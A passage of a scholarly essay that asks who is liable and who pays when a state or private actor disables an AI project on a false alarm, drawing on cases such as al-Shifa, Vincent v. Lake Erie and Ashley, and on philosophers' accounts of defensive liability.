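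This looks like a victory for the fact-relative view, but the United States never argued that it had made a reasonable mistake. It said that it was right. So the court decided who loses when the facts remain unclear, and left open what happens when a state has excellent evidence of an attack that later proves false. (The United States also owed nothing, because the court found that the strikes hadn't interfered with trade protected by the treaty under which Iran was suing.)

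The question came up again in January 2020, when Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, apparently mistaking it for a missile, and killed 176 people. In a series of posts on the blog *EJIL: Talk!*, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic pointed out that different branches of international law treat mistakes of fact in the use of lethal force differently, and that it is especially unclear whether an honest and reasonable mistake can make a state's resort to self-defence lawful. Regojo Montero (2022), in a thesis on the same disaster, also found the treatment fragmented across four branches.

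Human-rights law is fairly developed on this question. *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995) arose after British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. There was no bomb in the car, and none of the three had a detonator. The European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers' honest belief, held for good reasons, justified their decision to shoot. But it still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar and had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts.

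This seems the right way to think about a government's mistakes. The officer who orders a strike may hold a reasonable belief based on a file that someone else in the same government prepared carelessly. If only the officer's belief counted, states could escape blame by keeping their decision-makers badly informed. A commander who trusted the false report about the Chinese ship, for example, might have been reasonable even if the analyst wasn't.

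RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* goes further and proposes strict liability, under which a state would be responsible for a mistaken use of force however careful it had been. One argument for this is that every government says its belief was reasonable, and there is usually no court to test that claim. Strict liability would be harsh on a state that had two minutes to respond to what looked like an incoming missile, but much less harsh on one that had spent months watching a data centre.

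### Who pays between states

A state whose defence fails has committed a wrong and owes full reparation. If the defence succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state should compensate the other state for its material losses, and according to the commentary, the states involved are expected to agree on this. Hungary conceded in the Danube case that it would have owed compensation even if its plea of necessity had succeeded.

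The law of the sea has a more definite rule. Normally a warship may not board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas. Under Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), it may board one if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or one of a few other things. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship must receive compensation for any loss or damage, unless it did something that justified the suspicion.

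Under this rule, whether the boarding was lawful depends on the evidence, while who pays depends on the facts. The exception for suspicious behaviour resembles the idea that someone who culpably appears to pose a threat loses the right to compensation. The rule would suit AI inspections well, because a state could act on good evidence without having to be right, and the developer wouldn't have to pay for the state's mistake unless the developer had caused it.

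Article 110 alone would not have covered the Chinese ship, however, because nuclear components aren't on the article's list. The United States might have relied on the separate wartime right of states to search neutral ships for goods meant for the enemy.

States divided the costs differently in a 1969 convention on oil pollution, adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. A coastal state may take necessary measures against a wrecked foreign ship that threatens its shores, and it owes compensation only for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. This rule is easier to accept because there has been an actual wreck, whereas a suspected pirate ship or AI project may have posed no danger.

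The following table applies these rules to a state that acts on a reasonable false alarm.

| Ground | Was the act lawful? | Does the state have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Possibly, if the evidence established the peril and every other condition is met | Article 27 leaves it open |
| Countermeasures | No, if there was no breach | Yes |
| Self-defence | Disputed, and unlikely if the danger was a training run | Yes, if the act was unlawful |
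| Boarding a suspected pirate ship | Yes | Yes, unless the ship's own acts justified the suspicion |

### The strike on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998, Osama bin Laden's network bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at a training camp in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The Khartoum strike destroyed the factory, killed one person and injured about ten.

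President Clinton said that the factory was associated with bin Laden's network and was making an ingredient for nerve gas. The D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) recounts that he also said there was compelling evidence that the network was about to strike again, and that he told Congress the attacks were a necessary and proportionate response to an imminent threat. The American government claimed self-defence at the United Nations.

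The main physical evidence was a soil sample the CIA had obtained near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Critics replied that a single sample from outside the walls proved little. A chemist working for the factory's owner later tested samples from the site and found no trace of EMPTA. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request.

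Some of the mistakes were more basic. Officials had suggested that the factory made no medicines, when it openly made many. They also didn't know who owned it. Within three days of the strike they learned that the principal owner was a businessman, Salah Idris, and unnamed officials then began telling reporters that he had ties to bin Laden. One told the *Washington Post* that they suspected him of money laundering, according to an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling (2009). The Treasury froze about $24 million of his money and released it in 1999 after he sued.

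In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that Clinton and his senior advisers still believed they had been right, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The commission also thought that criticism of the strike had probably made officials more reluctant to use force against bin Laden later. The 100 units in the example do not include this harm from false alarms.

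Idris and his company tried nearly every route to compensation:

- They asked the CIA for compensation and a retraction, and it refused both.
- They sued for $50 million in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the government had taken their property. The court dismissed the claim in 2003, an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.
- A member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to compensate the victims and a resolution asking for an investigation. Both died in committee.
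- They sued again for at least $50 million, claiming negligence, trespass, defamation and a breach of international law. A district court dismissed the case in 2005 because the government was immune.

On appeal they dropped their claim for money and asked only for a retraction and for declarations that the government had broken international law and defamed them. In 2010, all nine judges of the D.C. Circuit ruled against them. The majority relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to Congress and the President. Judges may decide whether a government had the legal power to act, but not whether a military strike was wise, and the majority thought these claims would require the court to decide whether destroying the factory had been a mistake.

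No court ever found that al-Shifa was harmless or decided whether the belief had been reasonable, though the owners alleged that officials had acted with reckless disregard for the truth. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the owners were telling the truth, and dismissed the case anyway. The Court of Federal Claims came closest to giving a standard when it held that no compensation is due for property that the President has designated as enemy war-making property. In practice this rule is belief-relative, because the President's designation is enough even if it is wrong.

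### A mistaken strike on a data centre

Like al-Shifa, a data centre can serve both a dangerous purpose and an ordinary one. According to its owners, al-Shifa made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan. A large data centre may be running hospital records and payroll systems alongside the suspicious training run, and these workloads look the same from outside. The evidence would probably be secret too, and the strike might destroy much of what could confirm or refute it.

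Al-Shifa's owners would be unlikely to win in an American court. They couldn't easily sue elsewhere, because governments are generally immune from claims in foreign courts over their military acts. Their own government could take up the case, but the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. *“Mistakes” In War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds more generally that the people responsible for such mistakes often escape accountability, although the law holds both individuals and states responsible for some of these mistakes.

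A powerful state can get more redress when it is the victim of a mistake. In May 1999, nine months after the strike on al-Shifa, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, having mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and killed three people. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families and the injured, a payment it called voluntary, and $28 million for the building. Admitting this mistake was easier because an embassy has special legal protection and nobody could claim for long that the building was an arms agency. But China was also in a much better position than Sudan to insist on redress.

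If a strike under MAIM turned out to be mistaken, China or the United States might obtain payment as the victim, or might retaliate before anyone had discussed it. A smaller country hosting a foreign company's data centre might receive nothing, as Sudan did. States that seriously intend to enforce AI limits by sabotage could agree beforehand to compensate harmless projects, as they already do for ships boarded on unfounded suspicion, and name an arbitrator to decide which projects were harmless. Such an agreement would be much easier to negotiate before a strike, while no state knows whose data centre will be hit.

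## Whether people at the target may resist and others may help

People at a targeted project have to decide whether to fight back before a court can rule on whether the project was dangerous. Philosophers study this choice through the Resident case, a version of the story about the murderer's innocent twin. Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, calls the two people Resident and Twin. The authorities have warned Resident that the escaped killer will attack anyone on sight, so when Twin knocks, Resident lunges at him with a knife.

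It seems obvious that Twin may defend himself, even though Resident has acted sensibly throughout. The usual explanation is that Resident is liable to defensive harm, which also means that Resident may not fight back and others may help Twin.

A guard at a harmless AI project is in Twin's position, except that the guard usually defends an employer's property rather than their own life. Much less force is proportionate, so the guard might be justified in holding the actor back but surely not in killing them. There may also be time to talk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Twin could save himself by stepping aside, killing Resident would seem to wrong Resident. Likewise, an engineer who can prove that the run is harmless should show the actor the proof before anyone uses force.

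According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks that a defender's earlier choices also matter when the attacker isn't culpable. If the defender gave up a gentler option beforehand, force is harder to justify. A developer that refused for months to show outsiders its reassuring results would then have a weaker case for using force on someone who acted because they hadn't seen those results.

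### Who is liable

McMahan bases liability on responsibility for imposing a risk. Resident chose to attack, knowing that people who think they are defending themselves are sometimes wrong. The attack threatens Twin, who did nothing to lose his rights, so it is fairer for Resident to suffer the harm.

McMahan applies the same reasoning to a careful driver who loses control of the car, but not to someone whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb. Critics say that these cases differ only in how likely the harm was, and that small differences in likelihood shouldn't decide who may live. This criticism doesn't help the AI actor much, because they acted even though their own estimate implied an 80% chance that the run was harmless.

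A better objection is that gambles are normally optional. Suppose the escaped twin is a notorious child-killer, and Resident has a child in the house. The evidence then seems to *require* Resident to attack, and it is harsh to say that someone who did what their evidence required took a gamble and lost. An actor with strong evidence of a coming catastrophe could raise the same objection.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like Resident "minimally responsible" threateners, because they bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but aren't culpable for it. Several philosophers think such people are liable to less harm than a malicious attacker would be. If so, a guard isn't permitted to use as much force on a sincere actor as on a vandal, though the two may be hard to tell apart at the door.

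Kimberly Ferzan holds that only culpable people are liable. Resident, Twin and the actor in the reasonable false alarm are not culpable, so none of them is liable. Bolinger reads Ferzan as counting people as culpable only if they at least noticed the risk and dismissed it. In the baseless false alarm, an actor who knew that the evidence was weak would meet that condition, but one who never realised it might not.

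Jonathan Quong thinks Resident is liable for a different reason. The attack was permissible only because the evidence suggested that Twin had lost his right not to be attacked, but Twin still had that right. Quong argues that when we treat people as if they lacked rights they have, it is reasonable for us to bear the consequences of the mistake.

This works less well for the AI actor, who can argue that disabling the project was the lesser evil. The ratio of expected benefit to harm is ten to one. If five to one is enough to override people's rights, the act was permissible on the evidence even if everyone at the project kept all their rights. The actor treated nobody as lacking rights, so on Quong's account the actor isn't liable. If the ratio must be at least twenty to one, the act was permissible only if the developer had lost some rights, and the actor is liable.

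It is odd for a guard's position to depend on this, since the run is equally harmless either way. In Christie's sharper example, Albert hates Betty, who is stuck on a side track. A runaway trolley appears to be heading for five people on the main track, and Albert diverts it purely to kill Betty. The five were never in danger. Because the evidence supported diverting the trolley as the lesser evil, Quong's account implies that Albert isn't liable, which is hard to believe. Christie concludes that culpability has to matter.

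*The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* (Strawser 2023) bases liability on the threatening person's own evidence. People are liable only if they violate the norms that apply to them given that evidence. Resident and the actor in the reasonable false alarm don't violate those norms, but the actor in the baseless false alarm does. A developer whose careful tests missed a real danger also isn't liable, so an actor who disabled the project would have to justify doing so as the lesser evil.

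One of Quong's objections to views of this type involves soldiers who receive convincing but false evidence that their neighbours are about to attack, and so attack first. If liability depends only on the soldiers' own evidence, they aren't liable, yet the neighbours clearly may defend themselves.

Van der Vossen accepts this objection and instead judges liability by the evidence available to whoever is using force. The neighbours know they are innocent, so the soldiers are liable to them. In the Resident case, Twin is liable to Resident, but Resident is also liable to Twin, because Twin knows he is harmless. Van der Vossen calls this a tragedy in which both become liable through no fault of their own. He thinks this is fairer than making Resident bear the whole burden, since Twin also contributed by knocking on a stranger's door when he had a murderous twin.

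He argued that Resident does nothing wrong given the evidence, and so can't be violating any right of Twin's. The published reply, *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, makes liability depend on the facts and points out that people can sometimes permissibly infringe a right that its holder still has. Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, gives a good example, in which Pauline smashes the window of a closed pharmacy to get a drug for a man who is having a heart attack. She is fully justified, but the pharmacist still had a right to an intact window, so she owes him for it.

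The reply is convincing for the AI case, where the developer of a harmless system is in the pharmacist's position.

| Account | Actor in the reasonable false alarm | Actor in the baseless false alarm | Developer whose harmless system looked dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Ferzan | Not liable | Liable if culpable | Not liable |
| Quong | Liable only if the case for acting assumed that someone had lost rights | Liable, though Christie doubts that the account can explain why | Not liable |
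| Strawser | Not liable | Liable | Not liable if its own evidence was reassuring |
| Van der Vossen | Liable to people who know the run is harmless | Liable to people who know the run is harmless | Liable to the actor at most, and only if the alarm was reasonable |

A guard may have a case for using force even where the actor isn't liable. Suppose holding the actor back does 10 units of harm and certainly saves the project, which is worth 100. The benefit is again ten times the harm. If that ratio allows the actor to override the developer's rights, it also allows a guard who knows the run is harmless to override the actor's rights.

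### Developers that caused the alarm

All of this assumes that the developer did nothing to look dangerous. Suppose instead that it faked alarming test results to impress investors, and the actor believed the results.

Most accounts need an extra clause for people who fake a threat, like the prankster with the fake gun. Quong adds that people can become liable if they are responsible for others' reasonable belief that they are about to violate someone's rights. McMahan adds that if a person is fully responsible for appearing to pose a wrongful threat, the apparent victim doesn't become liable by attacking them. Bolinger quotes both clauses and complains that neither philosopher explains them much. It isn't obvious why someone should lose such an important right merely by causing a false belief.

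Ferzan's explanation is that people who culpably pretend to threaten others shouldn't be able to escape the consequences by saying they were only pretending. Bolinger's explanation is that they break a fair rule for sharing the risk of mistakes. The two explanations differ on careless exaggeration. A company that never considered how its publicity would frighten people isn't culpable in Ferzan's sense, but it could still lose protection under Bolinger's rule if it gave a publicly recognised signal of danger that it could easily have avoided giving. Bolinger allows, though, that someone who gave such a signal may sometimes keep the right to fight back.

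Clark (2025) argues in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* that such people keep the right not to be harmed but lose the benefits that normally come with it. In Clark's view, they aren't entitled to claim compensation, complain about the harm, fight back or call on others to defend them.

Clark's view seems to fit the case of the fake test results best. The developer really was harmless, but it would be outrageous for its managers to beat up someone who had believed them. They could also easily stop the attack by admitting that the results were fake.

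Only the people who caused the false appearance lose protection. An engineer who argued against the stunt keeps it, and so do the users. If 20 of the 100 units of harm would fall on such people, a guard could still defend the project on their behalf. The guard would then be doing 10 units of harm to prevent 20, which is a much weaker case than before.

A developer that publishes worrying results in good faith isn't pretending to be anything, so it should keep all of its protection, even if its warning turns out to have been too pessimistic.

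Some companies might want an attack. Ferzan discusses a man who insults his rival's mother so that the rival will try to hit him and he can hit back "in self-defence". She thinks it would be wrong for the rival to throw the punch, but that the man who provoked it has no right to defend himself against it. He may defend himself only against something worse than he predicted. On this view, a company that baited protesters into a blockade to discredit them would have no right to use force against the blockade, but it could still protect its staff if the protesters became violent. Lisa Hecht objects that this treats provokers more harshly than attackers, because a person who throws a punch keeps the right to resist a deadly response, while a person who foresees that an insult will provoke one loses it.

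### Resisting a justified act

George Fletcher holds that nobody may resist a justified act. He also thinks a mistaken attacker has at most an excuse, so on his view Twin may resist Resident, and the guard may resist the actor. But anyone who thinks a reasonable belief justifies the act must either accept that the guard may not resist or reject Fletcher's thesis and allow both sides to fight.

A duty to give way is very hard to accept. Twin would have to stand still while Resident stabbed him. A guard who had read the test results would have to step aside for someone who hadn't, because that person knew less. The project's staff would lose the right to protect their own work even if a rival company had forged the alarming evidence.

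Helen Frowe discusses a variation on the trolley problem in which an engineer is about to divert a trolley away from five people and towards a workman on the side track. The workman can save himself by blowing up the switch with a grenade, which would kill the engineer. Many people think he may do this, but Frowe disagrees because she thinks morality requires the engineer to save the five and can't also permit the workman to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a guard shouldn't stop the actor when the alarm is true. When the alarm is false, nobody needs saving, so Frowe's argument gives the guard no reason to step aside.

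If we let both sides fight, two people may each be justified in trying to kill the other. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers this paradoxical, but two permissions can conflict without contradiction, as when two people each may take the last seat on a bus. A fight does more harm than a race for a seat, though, and the stronger person will win whether or not they are right. The police also won't know whom to help.

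These problems are smaller if the two sides can share their evidence. Suppose again that holding the actor back does 10 units of harm, and that both people simply want to minimise everyone's expected losses. The actor should disable the project only if the risk is above 2%. Resisting prevents 100 units of harm, but it does 10 units of harm itself and gives up protection worth 5,000 units times the risk, so the guard should resist only if the risk is below 1.8%.

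The actor and the guard would never both have reason to fight if they agreed about the risk, but the actor thinks it is 20% and the guard has evidence that it is close to zero. On van der Vossen's view, the actor's permission also ends once the actor has good enough evidence that the guard is right. A guard merely shouting "it's safe!" doesn't provide that evidence, since guards would say so whether or not it was true.

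Letting the guard resist can still lead to catastrophe, because the guard's reassuring evidence may be misleading, and then a reasonable guard stops a reasonable actor from preventing it. On the fact-relative view, that guard did wrong but has an excuse, while on the evidence-relative view, nobody did anything wrong.

Some philosophers reject Fletcher's thesis even for acts that the facts justify. Steinhoff thinks that people who threaten unjust harm are liable even if they are justified. One argument for this view is that their victims can claim compensation. But a claim to compensation doesn't always come with a right to resist. For example, homeowners whose houses are demolished to build a road can claim compensation, but they aren't allowed to fight off the demolition crew.

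*In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) argues that people are liable only if they would act impermissibly, all things considered. On this view, the actor in the reasonable false alarm is not liable if permissibility depends on the evidence, but could be if it depends on the facts.

Fletcher's thesis is most plausible when the facts justify the act, because resisting then usually does more harm than good. Someone who thinks that a reasonable belief can justify an act can accept the thesis in those cases and still hold that a guard who knows the belief is mistaken may resist.

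### Helpers

An employee of a rival company might see the reassuring results but help the actor anyway, because the rival would benefit. Every view condemns that help. But under the usual legal rule, a justification covers any helper who knows about the justifying circumstances. If those circumstances are just the actor's evidence, the employee knows about them and would be covered too. To avoid this, supporters of the evidence-relative view should judge each helper by the helper's own evidence.

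The employee is also culpable, and so is liable even on Ferzan's account, which protects the actor. If a guard can stop the act only by harming either the actor or the employee, the guard should harm the employee. McMahan's account supports the same choice, because it requires the most responsible person to bear the harm when it can't be divided.

Van der Vossen permits someone who knows the danger is unreal to help the guards instead, since the actor is liable to anyone with that knowledge. This is harder to justify on accounts that let Twin fight back only because people may give extra weight to their own lives. A passer-by has no such reason to favour Twin over Resident, and a guard has little such reason to favour an employer's computers over the actor. Helpers may also need the consent of those they help. If the developer tells everyone to stand back so nobody gets hurt, a passer-by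 shouldn't insist on fighting for its property.

The helper's motive matters as well. In one of Steinhoff's examples, Gabi shoots Jill for money and unknowingly stops her from murdering Bill. Jill has no complaint, but that doesn't make the shot permissible. Likewise, someone who attacks the actor out of dislike, without knowing whether the project is safe, isn't justified just because the actor turns out to be liable.

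A colleague who helps after seeing the same evidence as the actor has made the same reasonable mistake and so has their own excuse, even though the law generally doesn't extend an actor's excuse to helpers. On the evidence-relative view, the actor and the colleague are both justified.

A friend who has only the actor's word has weaker evidence than the actor. Suppose the friend thinks there is a 5% chance that the actor's evidence is as good as the actor says, and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%. The friend's estimate should then be about 1.1%, which is below the 2% threshold. The friend therefore ought not to help, even though the actor may be justified.

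The actor is a helper too, because they claim to be defending everyone else. The philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that when someone in danger validly refuses protection, the benefit to that person no longer counts towards justifying harm to others. In his example, a rescuer can save five people in a lift only by killing an innocent bystander. If killing one person is justified to save five but not to save four, a single valid refusal makes the rescue wrong.

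In the AI case, suppose that the expected saving of 1,000 units is spread evenly over everyone and must be at least five times the harm of 100. The act would then become impermissible if more than half of humanity refused this protection. Critics will say that this lets some people veto the rescue of others who want it. The actor can also reply that most people have never heard of the project, so they haven't refused protection from the danger.

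## Who pays after a mistaken emergency act

The project's staff, owners and users are still 100 units worse off, however a court or a philosopher judges the actor. The actor may owe them compensation even if disabling the project was permissible, since people often owe money for things they were right to do.

### Debts from permitted acts

The best-known legal example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, which the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided in 1910. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm came up. By the time the crew finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and they couldn't get a tug. So they kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced any line that broke or chafed. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage.

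The judges thought the crew had shown good seamanship and that leaving would have been very unwise. The majority made the shipowner pay anyway, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the storm had driven a disabled ship into the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the case to a crew that takes a valuable cable lying on the dock: the cable's owner could surely recover its value, however good the crew's reason for taking it. Two judges dissented, arguing that anyone who builds a dock and contracts for ships to moor there accepts the risk of storms.

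Joel Feinberg (1977) gives a similar example in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food for three days and burns the furniture to keep warm. The backpacker is surely justified, but Feinberg thinks almost everyone would agree that they have to pay for the damage. He infers that the owner still had a right to the window, the food and the furniture, because we owe compensation only for something a person had a right to. We might offer sympathy or charity to someone who has merely had bad luck, but we would not owe them compensation.

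Feinberg borrows a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson. You *infringe* a right whenever you go against it, but you *violate* it only if you also act wrongly. The backpacker infringed the owner's right without violating it.

He applies the same idea to a case of Thomson's. A villain drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the tank. You owe the villain's heirs nothing, but you have a strong obligation to make amends in some way to the child's parents. The users of a dangerous AI project are a little like the child, since they are attached to a danger they didn't create.

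### Does a debt prove that a right was infringed?

If Feinberg is right, anyone who thinks the actor should pay after a reasonable false alarm must accept that the actor infringed somebody's rights. One way to resist this conclusion is to deny that the actor owes compensation.

The legal scholar George Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argues that philosophers have read far too much into the Minnesota case. Nobody's life was in danger in Duluth. One witness thought that, at worst, the ship would have run aground on soft mud. So the case is about sacrificing other people's property to save your own. Christie finds that most legal authority is against making people pay for property they destroy to save a life.

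He also thinks philosophers overlook how important it was that the crew kept replacing the lines. Suppose you park in a friend's driveway at the beach, and a storm throws your car against the house. It would be odd if you had to pay for the damage merely because the house kept your car out of the sea.

Christie may be right about the law, but his view is hard to accept as a moral claim about the cabin, because a backpacker who could easily afford a new window but refused to pay for one would be behaving badly.

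Feinberg's inference is easier to doubt, because the backpacker and the shipowner both gained from what they used, and perhaps that is why they owe money. Suppose instead that a hiker who is in no danger breaks into the cabin to shelter an unconscious stranger. The hiker owes the debt if it comes from infringing the owner's right, but the stranger owes it if it comes from the gain.

Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, owners must tolerate damage to their property if it averts a present danger of much greater harm, and they may claim compensation. But the code doesn't specify who has to pay when one person damages the property to save someone else, as de la Durantaye (2014) explains in *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden*. Courts and commentators have spent a century looking for a principled answer. In the United States, two of the Restatements, which are influential summaries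 of the law, make different people liable.

The actor in the AI case is in the hiker's position, because nearly all of the expected benefit of 1,000 units goes to other people. So even if disabling the project creates a debt, the actor may not owe it.

### The house in the path of the fire

On 24 December 1849, a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house blown up to stop it. The owners were carrying their goods out at the time and could have saved more of them, perhaps all, if he had let them continue. They sued, and a lower court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), and the owners got nothing.

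The judges worried that under any other rule, one stubborn owner could refuse to give up a house and the whole city might burn. They also worried that if Geary had to pay for goods the owners might have saved, people in his position would too often wait for the owners to empty the house until it was too late to blow it up.

The owners lost only the goods they could still have carried out, because the fire reached the site within minutes and would have destroyed the house anyway. The case resembles the true alarm in this respect, since a project about to destroy nearly everything, including itself, isn't worth much to its owners.

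Blowing up another house during the same fire was closer to a false alarm. In the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), the referees who heard the evidence found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed Dunbar's house. The city still owed him nothing, because its officials had no legal power to make the public liable for their actions. The court left open whether he could have sued the officials personally.

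The judges in *Surocco* added that anyone who tears down a building without "apparent or actual necessity" is liable. The word "apparent" suggests that someone like Geary would not be liable for a reasonable mistake. Teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School describe the American common-law rule similarly. It gives a complete defence to anyone who acts to protect the public and actually and reasonably believes the act is needed, unless a statute or constitution requires payment.

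A captain who saves his own ship has to pay for the damage he causes, while someone who blows up a house to save a city doesn't, apparently even if the city was never in danger. This is reasonable from the rescuer's point of view, but it makes one household pay for everyone's safety.

Geary's lawyers had a better idea, which was that if anybody had to pay, it should be the people whose property he had saved. They borrowed this from general average, a shipping rule under which the owners of everything that survives share the loss when a crew throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship. In the AI example, if the actor averted 10,000 units of harm by causing 100, each person would contribute 1% of what they would otherwise have lost.

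A false alarm saves nothing, so there are no survivors to share the loss this way. People would have to contribute because they *expected* to benefit, just as they pay for a fire brigade on nights when nothing burns. The lawyers also pointed out that a captain who throws goods overboard in a gale isn't liable just because the gale then dies down.

The court didn't take up this proposal, but it hoped the legislature would arrange some compensation. New York already had a law of this kind when fire destroyed hundreds of buildings there in 1835. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Print Works v. Lawrence*, the law allowed the mayor to have hazardous buildings destroyed and provided for compensating their owners.

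### Civil liability for a mistaken attack

The leading English case on mistaken self-defence and compensation began with a police raid in Hastings in January 1998. PC Christopher Sherwood entered a dark bedroom with his finger on the trigger and within seconds shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed. At Sherwood's trial for murder, the judge directed the jury to acquit him because there was no evidence to disprove self-defence. Ashley's father and son sued the chief constable, and in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008) the House of Lords considered whether an honest mistake is also a defence to a civil claim.

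In *Police Shootings and the Role of Tort*, Palmer and Steele list three rules the judges could have adopted. The most lenient requires only that the defendant honestly believed he was in danger. The next requires that the belief also be reasonable. The strictest requires a real and imminent risk of attack. These rules are close to the belief-relative, evidence-relative and fact-relative standards, respectively. All five judges chose the middle rule, though Lord Scott suggested he would have preferred the strictest, and two others left that option open.

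Lord Scott thought the civil rule should be harsher than the criminal one because, even if a man should not be punished for an honest mistake, an unreasonable mistake should not cancel somebody else's right not to be hurt. Defendants also have to prove self-defence in a civil case, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution has to disprove it. So in England the actor in the baseless false alarm might be acquitted and still have to pay for all the harm. In the reasonable false alarm, the actor would owe nothing, provided that self-defence was available at all.

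In *Ends, Means and Knowledge*, the economist David Friedman thinks that someone who injures a stranger because of a reasonable mistake has committed a tort but not a crime, and so owes compensation but doesn't deserve punishment. He takes the same view of governments that jail innocent people on convincing evidence.

The judges in *Ashley* did not decide whether a defendant can rely on a misleading appearance that the victim did nothing to create, a question that is important for AI. According to Fordham's *A Policeman, a Gun, and a Fatal Mistake* (2009), Lord Neuberger saw a strong argument for allowing it, because otherwise the law would come close to requiring the belief to be correct. But he admitted that allowing it could be unfair to the victim.

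Fordham would let defendants rely only on the victim's own conduct. She accepts that this is hard on a careful defendant, but thinks leaving people without a remedy for harm they could not prevent would be harsher. She also cites old cases suggesting that a person who hits an innocent bystander while defending himself can't plead self-defence. Her rule would work against most AI actors, since the developer often had no part in producing their evidence.

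PC Sherwood's evidence came partly from a briefing that the chief constable admitted the police had prepared negligently. Lord Neuberger thought that Sherwood should still be able to rely on it. Responsibility then moves to whoever got the briefing wrong. Similarly, an actor deceived by a forged report could say that the forger should pay, though someone would first have to identify the forger.

By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the chief constable had accepted liability for all the damage the shooting caused. Ashley's family still wanted a court to decide whether the shooting itself was unlawful. By three votes to two, the judges let them continue, even though winning would bring them no more money. This is another reason to doubt that we can learn much about rights from compensation, since the family could be paid in full without a court deciding whether Sherwood had been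 entitled to shoot.

### Dangerous things and misleading appearances

German private law makes payment depend partly on where the danger came from. Section 228, translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, allows someone to damage a thing to ward off a danger the thing itself poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The owner gets no compensation unless the person who did the damage was to blame for the danger. Section 904 covers damage to things that pose no danger. The harm averted must then be much greater than the harm done, and the owner can claim compensation.

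(The Minnesota judges drew a similar line when they pointed out that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened the ship.)

If the alarm were true, the developer's computers would probably fall under section 228, so the developer would bear the loss. A hospital whose server stood in the same building could claim compensation under section 904.

A reasonable false alarm fits neither section well, because both cover real dangers. German private law usually makes people pay only if they were at fault, so an actor who made a careful mistake might owe the hospital nothing, even though the hospital would have a claim if the danger had been real. A court could avoid this absurd result by applying section 904's compensation rule to mistaken rescuers too.

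German police law has a better answer in the concept of *Anscheinsgefahr*, or apparent danger. This is a situation that a careful officer would judge dangerous but that isn't. The police may act on it, but whoever later decides who pays can take into account that there was no danger.

The details vary between the German states. According to teaching notes from Heidelberg University, people responsible for a danger have to accept lawful police measures without compensation, while people who aren't responsible can receive payment. In a case about an unexploded bomb and the evacuation of a hospital, the regional appeal court OLG Nürnberg (2025) held that whoever is responsible for a dangerous thing has no claim to compensation.

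People who only *seemed* dangerous do better. Durner, in *Polizei- und Ordnungsrecht*, a lecture on the law of North Rhine-Westphalia, says that most lawyers would compensate them by analogy with uninvolved people. Bavaria has a similar rule about recovering costs. In *Regressanspruch bei Anscheinsgefahr oder Gefahrenverdacht* (2025), a case in which someone fled from the police and fell onto a parked car, the administrative court VG Ansbach held that the state can recover costs from a person who seemed dangerous only if that person turns out to have been responsible for the appearance. In March 2026, another Bavarian court, VG Regensburg (2026), cancelled a bill that the police had sent to someone in this position.

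Under rules like those for suspected pirate ships, officials could lawfully disable a harmless AI project if they had good evidence that it was dangerous. The state would pay compensation unless the developer had made the project look dangerous. But these rules cover officials, and the actor in the example is a private person.

### Four possible payers

The 100 units of loss could stay with the people at the target, or they could fall on the actor, on a developer that caused the false appearance of an emergency, or on the public. Suppose the developer lost 70 of them and its users and staff lost the other 30.

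If the actor has to pay whenever the danger was unreal, the actor expects an 80% chance of owing 100 units. The expected bill is therefore 80 units, while the expected benefit of 1,000 units goes almost entirely to other people. A selfish person would never act on these terms, but a perfectly impartial person would ignore the bill because it only moves money from one person to another.

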